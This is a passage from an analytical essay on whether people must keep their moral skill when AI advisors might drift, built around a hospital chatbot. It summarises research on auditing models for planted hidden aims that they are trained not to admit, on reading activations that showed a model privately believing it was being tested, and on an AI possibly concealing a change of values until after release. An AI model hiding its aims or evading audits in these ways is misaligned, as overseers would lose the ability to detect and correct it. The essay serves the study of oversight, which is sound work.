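Finally, she has to tell someone who can compare her report with others and act on it. A rough calculation with invented numbers shows how these steps combine. Suppose 500 nurses each get one piece of subtly bad advice a month and read it carefully half the time. When they read it carefully, they see the fault 60% of the time. When they see the fault, they suspect the chatbot's values 30% of the time, and they report 40% of those suspicions. That comes to 18 reports a month, or 3.6% of the cases. If the nurses lose their moral skill and see the fault in only 10% of the advice they read carefully, there will be 3 reports a month.

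Suppose that staff also send in about 20 mistaken complaints about the chatbot each month, and that this number varies by four or five from month to month by chance. An extra 18 reports would stand out, while an extra 3 would look like normal variation. Most of the skilled nurses still miss the problem or don't report it, but the reports from the rest reveal it. This is probably the best argument for the reserve. It works if enough nurses see the fault, whichever nurses they are, and if they haven't all drifted with the chatbot.

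The other steps matter as much as skill. If nurses reported 10% of their suspicions instead of 40%, because the form was long or the last three reports had gone unanswered, the 18 reports would fall to 4 or 5. In OpenAI's case, skilled people noticed and told the people in charge, who launched the update anyway. OpenAI has since committed to blocking a launch when its testers have serious doubts, even if the measurements look good. The nurse's report about the missing forty minutes would need to reach someone with the same authority.

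## Can other checks on the AI replace human moral judgment?

On the invented figures, even 500 skilled nurses would report fewer than one in 25 pieces of subtly bad advice. A machine could check every answer without getting tired. If machines can reliably detect when a chatbot's values have changed, and don't fail in the same cases as the chatbot, then in the earlier hospital model the nurses' moral skill adds little safety.

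### Asking a stored earlier version

The hospital's supplier could keep a copy of the version that the panel certified in 2027 and ask it and each later version the same questions. Unlike a stored answer key, the old version can answer questions nobody had thought of in 2027. Because the stored copy doesn't change, the comparison can also reveal slow drift that a nurse might get used to.

Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, shows a careful way to test whether a model's dispositions have changed. Two batches of answers from one unchanged model differ a little by chance, so Kaplan measured that difference first. He then fine-tuned two small models on medical advice, some of it subtly harmful, and raised the harmful share in steps to see how large a change had to be for the test to detect it. The test reliably detected shifts of a few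 percentage points.

An AI judge sorted the answers into aligned and misaligned. Its biases do less damage when comparing old and new answers than in a single test, because a judge that is equally lenient towards both sets doesn't favour either. But the comparison doesn't help if the judge can't detect the change. For example, a judge that doesn't classify leaving a forty-minute delay out of an incident report as misaligned will give the same mark to a report that mentions the delay and one that omits it.

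The stored version also shares most of its training with the new one. That matters little for detecting a change, but a fault already present in 2027 will be in both versions, so comparing them will never reveal it.

A more worrying result comes from the one of Kaplan's two models that can reason step by step before it answers. Even when three-quarters of its training advice was harmful, its answers looked like those of a model trained only on correct advice, although readings of its internal activity had moved steadily. When Kaplan switched the reasoning off, the answers shifted too. A supplier that tested the chatbot with reasoning on, then turned it off to save money, could miss such a change. So could anyone who checked only an overall score, because the shift was concentrated in a few kinds of question.

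Models' answers to moral questions are also noisy. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) found that retelling a scenario from a different perspective flipped models' verdicts more than a fifth of the time. Both versions therefore need many questions, each asked in exactly the same words every time.

The hospital probably can't do any of this by itself, because the model runs on the provider's computers. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) points out that a provider can replace the model behind a name, and nothing in an old audit result would show that the result is out of date. Smaller changes also happen under the same name. In *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026), one component of a model's moral judgments halved over seven weeks, while a related component stayed the same to three decimal places. The researchers found no notice of any change.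 If only the provider holds the old copy, the comparison offers little protection against the provider corrupting the model's values.

### Comparing models from different developers

The hospital could instead put the nurse's questions to chatbots from several companies and look into any disagreement. If one company's update goes wrong, its chatbot's answers should differ from the others'.

Checking one company's model against another's works only if the models make different mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined 71 models' answers to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option about 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected by chance. Comparing two models' answers would therefore reveal a disagreement on only about 40% of the questions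 both got wrong, instead of 67%. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports the same trend and also finds that AI judges give higher marks to models that resemble them. Using another type of AI as the judge may not help much, since *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that such systems went wrong in the same places as language models.

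Most of those questions were factual or had a mark scheme. On moral questions it is harder to say what counts as a shared error, but models do agree with one another unusually closely. Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues (2026), in *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, gave 500 short moral cases to people and to models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Two models gave the same verdict 91% of the time, and two people did so 88% of the time. The gap was much wider when they picked the principles that made an act wrong, such as harm or broken promises. Two models' choices overlapped by 69%, and two people's by 42%.

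The models may agree because they are right. But if the companies trained them on much the same text by much the same methods, their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. A change in that text or those methods could then shift all their answers at once.

*Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) found that companies' models differ systematically in how much weight they give to care, fairness, loyalty and other values. One model's judgments can therefore change a lot and still fall within the normal spread between models. In *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026), chatbots scored the same presidential actions at different times. For Google's and Anthropic's models, scores given 25 days apart differed by 0.46 to 0.62 points on average, while rival models' scores on the same day were mostly 0.67 to 0.88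 points away. Comparing a model with its own past answers can thus reveal smaller changes than comparing it with rivals, which is mainly useful for catching a large change at one company.

### Auditing for hidden aims

Both kinds of comparison depend on asking the right questions. Auditors are supposed to find faults that nobody has listed in advance. To test them, researchers plant a fault in a model, train the model not to reveal it, and see which auditors find it.

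In 2025 Marks and colleagues gave a model a hidden aim, to exploit its own training rewards, and three of four human teams found it. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) describe that work and note that people can take part in such an exercise only once, because afterwards they know the answer. They replaced the teams with an AI agent and gave it 56 models, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattering everybody or quietly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions.

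The agent questioned each model and then made ten guesses, succeeding if any of them was right. It succeeded 35.5% of the time with ordinary chat and 58% with the best extra tool, which used a second AI to write many varied passages for the model to continue. It did worst, averaging 22% across all the tools, on models that had learned their fault from example conversations and had been through the stronger of two kinds of training against admitting it.

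The agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model now well behind the best, so these rates probably understate what an AI auditor can do today. But a real auditor with ten suspicions has no answer key to show which are correct. Sheshadri and colleagues also think planted faults may be easier to find than faults that emerge more diffusely in training, and the softened incident report would be one of the diffuse ones.

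In some of its failed runs, the agent had summaries describing a model that grew steadily more enthusiastic as a conversation went on, but it attributed this to flattery. Sheshadri and colleagues conclude that it is easy to test a hypothesis but hard to think of the right one. Similarly, an auditor won't find the forty minutes missing from an incident report if it never considers what the report leaves out, however many questions it asks.

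That makes the auditor's values important. In this experiment, a Claude model wrote the conversations that taught some of the faults, and another Claude model searched for those faults. Nobody showed that this affected the results, but an auditor with the same training as the advisor may share its blind spots.

### Reading the model's internal activity

A language model turns a question into an answer using long lists of numbers called activations. If researchers could read these directly, they wouldn't have to rely on what the model writes. Kaplan's reasoning model shows why that would be useful.

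*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that translates a language model's activations into text. One AI module describes the activations, and a second tries to rebuild them from the description alone. Training rewards the pair for an accurate rebuild, so a description that omits something important tends to score badly. When Anthropic audited Claude Opus 4.6 before release, the tool revealed cases in which Claude believed it was being tested but didn't say so.

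This check doesn't rely on the model's answers, but it isn't fully independent of the model, because both modules start as copies of it. If the model's representation of what counts as harming a patient is distorted, the translator may start with the same distortion. The training also doesn't directly reward descriptions for being true, so the researchers confirmed their findings by other methods.

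In *AuditBench*, tools that looked inside the model did worse overall than the best tools that only prompted it. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) says that Anthropic's interpretability team has shifted from trying to understand models completely to working on tools that can improve safety within 6 to 18 months. These tools are increasingly needed because newer models do more of their thinking without writing it down. Anthropic already runs monitors based on such tools, but the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) warns that many monitoring techniques are new, and that some of the most useful ones may get worse as AI develops.

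All four checks will probably improve, and it makes sense to use them together because they have different weaknesses. A stored version can catch a change that every company's models share, and reading activations can catch a change that doesn't show in the answers. The checks may already detect changes better than most nurses do.

### The ants on the ward

Suppose ants get into a ward. The old version of the chatbot recommends poison bait, which would kill about 50,000 of them. The new version recommends blocking their way in and luring them outside. That takes three weeks longer, and there is a 1% chance that an ant carries an infection to a patient in the meantime.

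The two versions agree on these facts. They differ in how bad they consider an ant's death to be, compared with one patient's infection:

| | Weight of one ant | Harm from the bait (50,000 ants) | Harm from waiting (1% of an infection) | Advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old version | one billionth | 0.00005 | 0.01 | Bait |
| New version | one millionth | 0.05 | 0.01 | Lure them out |

The advice switches at a weight of one five-millionth. The new version has raised the weight a thousandfold.

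The checks would easily detect this change. The stored version's answers differ from the new one's, and rival models' answers may differ too. An auditor would probably notice, since the agent in *AuditBench* found a planted concern for animals in 60 of 64 runs using only ordinary chat. The hospital would then know for certain that its chatbot gives ants more weight than it used to. It still wouldn't know whether to ask for the old version back, because a comparison shows only that the values have changed. The change could be value drift or moral progress of the kind that led people to give up bear-baiting.

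The people who design the checks often settle such questions beforehand. Sheshadri and colleagues included the concern for animals in their list of worrying behaviours. The behaviour as they define it also involves withholding information from users who might harm animals. That is a fault on almost any view, but caring strongly about animals isn't obviously a fault. Kaplan used only questions whose right answer no reasonable reviewer would dispute, which is sensible for an instrument but excludes disputed cases like the ants.

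Another test requires very little moral skill. The new version's answer may differ only because it reflects new research on whether ants feel pain. To check, the supplier could tell both versions to make the same assumption about ants' pain and ask again. If the gap disappears, the chatbot's factual beliefs have changed but its values have not.

### How an argument could change an AI's values

If the gap remains, the cause might be an accident of training or an argument. Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment*, discuss a family of arguments that could drastically change an AI's values. In their example, someone believes that baobab trees are native to Australia, then learns that the belief came from a pill designed to produce it. The belief might still be true by coincidence, but the person no longer has any reason to hold it. According to evolutionary debunking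 arguments, moral beliefs are unjustified in the same way, because natural selection shaped them and doesn't track moral truth.

Some versions of the argument target all of morality. According to one narrower version, people rank humans above other animals because of a tribal tendency to favour their own group. An AI that accepted this version might well give ants more moral weight. It might also discard other beliefs with tribal roots, such as the belief that friends and family have special importance, which Dale and Saad suggest may be perfectly justified.

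Whether any of these arguments succeeds is very controversial, but an AI could be moved by a bad one. If it first meets the argument after release, it may pass every test and change afterwards. Dale and Saad go through the obvious precautions and find problems with each:

- Developers could remove the arguments from the training data. But the premises are scattered all over human writing, and a capable AI with internet access would find them anyway. It might even infer that someone had hidden them because they were good.
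- Training an AI to accept every such argument would soon leave it with terrible values.
- Training it to accept only the good ones requires agreement on which those are, and the experts disagree. An AI might also conceal a change of mind until after its release, or seek out whichever arguments lead to the values it would prefer to have.

Even if engineers trace the cause of the change, somebody still has to judge whether the new weight has a worse origin than the old one. Suppose they find that the new weight came from a stray batch of children's stories about brave insects. This is rather like finding out about the pill, and it removes any reason to trust the new weight. But the old version learned its weight from human writing, and people's indifference to insects may owe something to evolution and a good deal to convenience. If a disreputable origin counts against the new weight, it may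 count against the old one too.

Dale and Saad think it is safer for an AI to change its values too little than too much. Responding correctly to an argument for changing its values wouldn't make a dangerous AI safe, but responding wrongly could make almost any powerful AI dangerous. They propose a parliament of AIs with very different outlooks, which could act only when most or all of them agreed. An argument that swayed a utilitarian member might not sway a member with common-sense morality. The parliament would then do nothing, and if that was a mistake, people could usually correct it later.

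The proposal depends on real differences between the members. Dale and Saad's example uses three copies of GPT-4 fine-tuned to hold different philosophies, but the evidence on shared errors suggests that such copies would still have a lot in common. Dale and Saad also suggest other sources of diversity, including different architectures and training data, and allow for a human veto. Doing nothing when the members disagree can also allow harm to continue. When surgeons were operating on newborns with little or no anaesthetic, a parliament that couldn't agree would have let them carry on.

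### Whose verdict should count

Defenders of the reserve view think the ant example shows why machines can't do all the checking. Someone has to make a moral judgment about whether the new weight is better than the old one. If another AI makes that judgment, the same question arises about its values.

Their opponents can repeat that people may end up overruling a better judge. Bentham's Bulldog uses two theories about future populations to illustrate how much could depend on this. On one, the best future has the greatest total welfare, even if that means enormous numbers of barely happy lives. On the other, a life adds value only if its welfare is above a certain level, so the first theory's ideal future might be actively bad. Philosophers who have spent their careers on the question haven't settled it. Insects pose a similar problem, since there are so many of them and each may have very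 little welfare.

This is a good reason to distrust a quick human verdict. It is a weaker reason to trust the new version, because the record of good advice comes from the old version, which recommends the bait. An update that changed how much moral weight the chatbot gives an ant might also have damaged its reasoning. Anyone who wants to defer to the better judge still has to work out which version that is, which brings back the credentials problem.

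The supplier could show the stored version the new version's argument, along with the best objections, and see whether it accepts the argument. If it does, the change at least looks like something the old values would have led to on reflection. If it doesn't, the change is more likely to have been an accident. The old version might still accept a bad argument, particularly one that appeals to a weakness the two versions share.

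### Making the AI explain the change

A middle position is that an AI may change its values only if it can explain the change in terms people can follow. The chatbot would have to explain why an ant deserves a thousand times more weight than before. It might cite research on pain in insects and ask what difference between ants and mice could justify poisoning ants without hesitation.

People who would never have come up with this argument can still look for flaws in it. They can check that the research exists and test the principle on other cases, for instance by asking whether it would forbid washing bed linen, since that kills dust mites. Finding a flaw in an argument is usually easier than working out from scratch how much moral weight an ant should have.

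But the explanation may have nothing to do with the change. Even if the batch of children's stories was the cause, a capable chatbot could still write an excellent essay on insect pain. Machidon and colleagues say that a model's stated reasons aren't evidence of what produced its verdict. The supplier also can't count on people to notice a weak explanation, because participants in the experiments by Landes and colleagues readily accepted advice that merely seemed good enough.

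So the supplier should test the explanation as well as read it. If the chatbot raised the weight because of evidence about pain, it should lower the weight when told that the studies were fraudulent, and it should give less weight to insects for which the evidence is weaker. If the weight stays at one millionth whatever the evidence, the stated reason isn't the real one. A clerk could run this test, and it would catch many accidental changes, though not a sincere argument with a false moral premise.

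Some correct explanations may also be too hard for people to follow, and the rule would then block a real improvement. How much that matters depends on the decision. If the AI proposes to reshape farming across a continent, or to commit resources that nobody can get back, Dale and Saad's reason for caution is strong, and waiting for an explanation that people can understand seems worthwhile. On the ward, little is at stake either way, and the staff can decide differently the next time ants get in.

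The rule also needs people who can judge the explanation. Suppose the chatbot replies that its principle does count against washing the linen and recommends that hospitals wash it less often. Someone then has to decide whether this conclusion refutes the principle or is a surprising truth about mites. The supplier's engineers can't find the answer in the activations, and the old version's opinion doesn't settle the question either.

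## How much moral skill to keep, in whom, and at what cost

If people have to judge whether a principle that protects dust mites is absurd or true, some of them must keep the moral skill to do so. A dozen people might be enough, or every nurse might need the skill. Either way, they need to practise, and their mistakes shouldn't harm patients. Navies and airlines have already faced a simpler version of this problem with skills that machines took over.

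### Navigating by the stars

Celestial navigation means working out a ship's position from the height of the sun, moon, planets or stars above the horizon, measured with a sextant. GPS is quicker and more precise, so the US Navy stopped teaching the older method. *Charting a New Course* (Arneson, 2015) reports that the Navy's university training programme dropped it in 2000 and the Naval Academy in 2006. The Academy brought it back in 2015 because electronic systems can break down or come under attack.

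The Navy doesn't expect the same skill of everyone. Students at the Academy got three hours of celestial navigation, and Ocean Navigator reported that they learned the theory without learning to use a sextant. Officers at the Navy's school in Newport got 26 hours, including sextant practice. The Department of War's *Graduates of Navy's Surface Navigation Course Steer Fleet* reports that the Newport course for ships' navigators, which also covers electronic systems, has since grown from five weeks to seven. Ships crossing an ocean now have to practise celestial navigation on the way.

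Requiring practice doesn't guarantee that it happens. Navy rules have required every ship to do a daily celestial exercise since 2015, according to O'Donnell and Chlaupek's *Ships Must Practice Celestial Navigation* (2025). O'Donnell, who teaches the Newport course, asked more than 1,000 students whether they had ever done one, and fewer than half had. Most admitted it was the first part of the job they dropped when they had too much paperwork. The Coast Guard has a similar rule for its largest ships, but the U.S. Naval Institute's *Instill Fundamentals Seamanship and Navigation* says that officers pay little attention to most of the service's sextants.

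The best evidence that a crew can revive the skill comes from the USS *Essex*, which sailed from Hawaii to California in February 2022 with no electronic navigation on the bridge. It covered more than 1,800 nautical miles in five days and arrived on time. It was 5 miles off course on the first day and stayed within 2 miles after that. But Chlaupek, its navigator, had spent months training the crew, who had plotted their position by the stars on two earlier ocean crossings and checked the results against GPS. During the voyage she and O'Donnell spent about 18 hours a day on or near the bridge, and the calculations alone took three to four hours a day. Because the *Essex* was a single, well-prepared ship, its voyage is weak evidence about the many ships that skip the daily exercise.

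The captain of another ship, the *Benfold*, was too rusty to teach celestial navigation. He turned to four visiting cadets from the US Merchant Marine Academy, which had never stopped requiring it, according to gCaptain's *CELNAV US Merchant Marine Cadets Help Navy Knock Rust Off Sextants*. The Navy could relearn the skill because a separate institution had kept it. If every hospital, school and church relied on the same few chatbots, there might be nobody left to teach moral skill.

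O'Donnell thinks the training also makes people better at using the electronics. Someone who has learned to navigate by hand can look at the screen and say "that doesn't look right", then start looking for the fault. Defenders of the reserve view hope a skilled nurse would do the same with a chatbot, though O'Donnell's claim is a teacher's impression and not a test result. Navigators also have an advantage over the nurse, because they can check a star sighting against GPS and learn from the difference.

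Airlines have a similar problem with flying by hand. In 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration advised airlines, but did not require them, to give pilots more chances to do it, for instance when the workload was low, since hand flying takes attention the crew may need elsewhere. The following year, Stephen Casner and colleagues published a test of 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots could still control the aircraft and scan the instruments fairly well, even if they rarely practised. They had more trouble keeping track of their position without a map display, working out what to do next and recognizing failed instruments. Moral skill would probably fade in a similar way, so a nurse who relies on a chatbot should mostly practise hard cases.

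### A few assessors or everyone

A small panel of trained moral assessors would take much less staff time than keeping everyone in practice. Suppose 500 nurses in a group of hospitals each spend ten minutes a week thinking through a hard question before they ask the chatbot. That takes a little over 4,000 hours a year, or about two and a half full-time jobs. Across a hundred such groups, it would take about 250 full-time jobs, while a single panel of ten might serve them all.

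But the panel sees only the cases that someone sends it or that it thinks to ask about. Nurses see bad advice on the day the chatbot gives it. Once their reports arrive, the panel's ten assessors can study them together and reach a decision within a week or two, which 500 busy nurses can't easily do.

Five hundred nurses will probably hold a wider range of moral views than any ten people, but that advantage shrinks if one chatbot has moved all their views in the same direction. A hospital can choose ten assessors who disagree with one another and ask them not to consult the chatbot on moral questions, which would be hard to enforce with 500 people.

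The panel is easier to bribe than the nurses. A supplier that wanted lenient reviews would need to win over only six of its ten members, perhaps with offers of consulting work. It couldn't bribe 500 nurses without someone revealing it. But it might not need to bribe them if it could change their views by retraining the chatbot they all consult.

People may also object to ten strangers deciding how much an ant matters. In *Rage against the authority machines*, Landes and colleagues cite the philosopher Fileva's argument that everyone owes it to their community to use their own moral judgment. On this view, people who leave moral judgment to others are free-riding, and a community that never questions its moral authorities may follow them into error. Choosing the assessors by lot and training them, somewhat like a jury, would meet part of this objection, but only if ordinary people still had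 enough moral skill for training to build on.

Nurses are therefore better placed to notice that something is wrong, and assessors are better placed to work out what it is and what to do about it.

Some people will need more skill than others. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (Wood and Rebera, 2026) uses the military as its main example, where senior officers are supposed to know which subordinates have good judgment and take decisions away from those who don't. Wood and Rebera treat judgment as a limited resource that a person uses up during the day and recovers with rest. On their view, a commander should by default make decisions without AI systems whose workings nobody can follow, and hand some over to them only if she would otherwise run out of judgment before making all the important decisions. If she has handed decisions over and still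 has plenty of judgment left at the end of the day, she handed over too many.

This rule would give the nurse a lot of practice, but it doesn't suit her work very well. If she plans to finish each shift with almost no judgment left, she will have too little for the unsteady surgeon who walks in at the end. She would also always hand over the most tiring questions first, and those are the hard cases she most needs to practise. Wood and Rebera admit that they have no sure remedy for the loss of a skill that people always delegate first. And if the chatbot is a much better judge than she is, her patients get worse decisions when she decides without it.

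### What an institution can lose

A hospital could get worse at acting ethically even if its nurses were skilled. Hovd argues that this kind of institutional decline is the likelier danger in the military. An army exists to protect a political community, which no soldier can do alone, so Hovd cares most about whether the army as a whole still acts well. He thinks it is largely unproblematic if ethical knowledge moves from soldiers' heads into the design of rules and machines, as long as the institution doesn't lose it.

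Hovd compares this kind of loss to a change in the rules of basketball. In 1951 the American professional league widened the lane in front of the basket, which made very tall players such as George Mikan less dominant. Mikan was as good as before, but his skills were less useful under the new rules. Similarly, a technology can leave soldiers' characters unchanged but alter the institution so much that those characters are no longer enough.

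Hovd's example is the American use of drones against the Taliban and al-Qaeda. Drones made air strikes cheaper and removed the risk to pilots, so the United States could use air power on a larger scale. Harold Koh, the State Department's legal adviser, argued that nothing about the technology itself was unlawful, and that the country had targeted enemy leaders from the air since the Second World War. Hovd replies that this leaves out the scale. People on the ground lived under constant watch by armed drones. Someone judging a single strike wouldn't see that, so drone operators could be as conscientious as any earlier pilots and still miss it.

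Something similar could happen to incident reports. Suppose a hospital manager who wanted to tone them down used to have to persuade each nurse separately, and some refused. Now a chatbot drafts every report, so the manager only has to change its standing instructions. Each nurse sees one slightly vague report and has no strong reason to object. The hospital has lost the protection of their refusals, even though the nurses have kept all their moral skill. To restore that protection, the hospital needs someone who reads the reports in bulk, has the skill to see what is wrong with the pattern, and has the power to stop it.

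Hovd shows that where the hospital puts its skilled people may matter more than how many it has. But moving ethical knowledge into a chatbot is riskier than moving it into a rule book. A rule book stays the same until somebody rewrites it, and anyone can then compare the two versions. If most of a hospital's knowledge about honesty with families is in its chatbot, one update could erase much of it. Hovd also doesn't answer the intrinsic-worth view, since he says his concern is how well institutions work, not the well-being of the professionals in them.

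### Advisors that leave the judging to the user

Another way to keep moral skill is to change how the AI gives advice. Landes and colleagues distinguish authority machines, which tell people what is right, from inspiration machines, which help people see it for themselves, as someone might point to the window instead of saying that it is raining. They argue that only inspiration machines are likely to make people morally better.

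An inspiration machine doesn't always have to be right to be useful. In one example, a biologist's colleague jokes, as he always does, that she has messed up her statistics. The joke isn't evidence of a mistake, but it prompts her to check, and she finds one. Similarly, if a chatbot's values drifted, a nurse who had worked out her moral views by checking its suggestions herself would have less reason to doubt those views than one who had taken them on trust.

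But an advisor that only points out considerations still selects which ones to mention. A chatbot that never asks about the forty-minute delay could lead the nurse to a bad decision that she thinks is entirely her own, and she might then defend it more firmly than she would defend advice she had been given.

Landes and colleagues favour the Socratic assistant that Lara and Deckers proposed in 2020. It would supply relevant facts, point out vague terms, contradictions and signs of bias, and help the user carry out her decision. Mostly it would ask questions, such as "What makes you think that?" and "Why do you think this is the best reason?" If the nurse wanted to leave the delay out of the report, the assistant might ask what the family would want to know, and whether she would accept the same omission if the patient were her father. It wouldn't start from a fixed set of values, but its questions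 still wouldn't be neutral, because somebody has to decide which ones are worth asking.

Phrasing advice as a question isn't enough. If a waiter asks a customer whether she is really sure she wants the steak, she will probably hear a recommendation. The user has to find the advisor worth listening to without treating it as an authority, and Landes and colleagues accept that this is hard. Moral thinking is tiring and can be unpleasant, and people expect an assistant to make life easier. Market pressure may also work against this kind of advisor, since Claude users gave above-average approval to conversations in which they handed over their moral judgment.

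The case for these designs is philosophical, and Landes and colleagues report no trial of one. The nearest evidence is from mathematics. Students whose AI tutor made them work through the problems did about as well, after losing access to it, as students who had never had AI. That suggests a good design can prevent some of the harm, but moral questions may be different.

### Treating the advice as one reason among others

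The nurse could also add an ordinary chatbot's answer to the reasons she already has. Lange thinks a reliable AI's answer should count in this way, as a contributory reason. He argues that this would help experts keep their skills, because they would have to stay alert for errors and for evidence the AI had missed.

Lange's rule may preserve less skill than he hopes. It still makes deference the default, so on most days the nurse could follow the chatbot after a quick look for exceptions. Lange doesn't test whether people who follow the rule stay in practice.

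A stronger reason for her to form her own view is that she can be more careful when the chatbot disagrees with her. Suppose the chatbot is right on 95% of yes-or-no questions, she is right on 80%, and their errors are unrelated. When they agree, they are right about 99% of the time, but when they disagree, the chatbot is right only about 83% of the time. She should still follow it if she has to choose at once, but otherwise she has good reason to ask a colleague first.

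On these numbers, the nurse and the chatbot would disagree on 23 questions out of 100, and those 23 would include 4 of the chatbot's 5 mistakes. A nurse who never formed her own view would not know which 23 to ask about. The benefit depends on the nurse's errors being unrelated to the chatbot's, so it shrinks if she learned her moral views from it.

### Practising without harming patients

All this practice takes time, and some of it could hurt people. The most obvious way for the nurse to practise is to act on her own judgment without the chatbot. On the same numbers, she would make 20 mistakes in 100 decisions instead of 5. Suppose that one wrong decision in 50 harms a patient. In the earlier model, where the other checks sometimes fail together with the AI, the skill of the whole staff saved about 10 patients a year. About 3,400 practice decisions a year, or seven for each of 500 nurses,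 would cancel that benefit.

She can avoid most of this harm by judging before she sees the advice, in line with the principle of epistemic heed, and writing her view down. This takes perhaps ten minutes. The patient is no worse off unless the delay matters, and may be better off if disagreeing with the chatbot leads the nurse to consult a colleague. The written note matters because people easily persuade themselves that they would have given the same answer anyway. It also gives the hospital a record of what its nurses think without the chatbot, which would help it notice if their views were changing along with the chatbot's.

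The *Essex* is a possible model for decisions that a nurse should sometimes make alone. A second team followed the ship on GPS and kept quiet, with orders to step in only if the ship went 10 nautical miles off course, according to the U.S. Navy's *Stars Guide Essex Home*. The USS *Patriot* had a similar back-up team, and one of the ship's sailors told DVIDS, the US military's media service, that knowing the team was there helped the navigators focus. A senior nurse could likewise read a junior colleague's decision before it took effect and speak up only if it might do serious harm. The *Essex* crew also practised in the open Pacific, where an error of 5 miles didn't matter. Nurses could similarly start with questions on which a poor answer would be easy to put right.

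Practicing on old cases is safer still. Staff on a ward could spend an hour a month on a real case from the ward's own files, with the names removed, and defend their answers to one another before learning what happened. The outcome wouldn't prove who was right, but colleagues could point out what someone had missed. The hospital would have to protect that hour, or the practice would lapse, as the Navy's daily exercise did.

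Written exercises don't train every part of moral skill. Hovd quotes Vallor's view that soldiers can't acquire virtues in a classroom or even in a simulator, because nothing there has lasting moral consequences. Hovd disagrees, but a nurse plausibly can't learn to confront a surgeon by writing about it. She could practise speaking up in smaller matters, where the worst result is some awkwardness.

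### What developers want from their chatbots

Developers could build some of this practice into general chatbots, and their published policies are mildly favourable to it. In its constitution for the model, Anthropic asks Claude to encourage independent thinking over reliance on Claude and to respect people's right to reach their own conclusions. Anthropic accepts some reliance, depending largely on whether the person would, on reflection, endorse it. For example, someone may want a piece of code without wanting to learn programming.

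In October 2026, OpenAI reorganized its Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave. Human agency is now one of its five main values, but its foundation is faithfulness to human intent, and it treats a person's instructions as ordinarily the clearest sign of what that person values. A nurse who asks only for a moral verdict at the end of a long shift will therefore probably get one, and a long discussion instead would be annoying. A chatbot could still offer to hear her view first and give its own straight away if she declined.

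Anthropic's test works well for someone who would be sorry to lose her moral skill. It is less useful for Howell's character Gary, who is happy to ask an app about every moral question and would endorse that reliance after any amount of reflection. If his moral judgment matters only to him, his endorsement may be enough to justify the reliance. But if his judgment also helps protect his patients from an advisor that has gone wrong, they have a stake in whether he keeps it.
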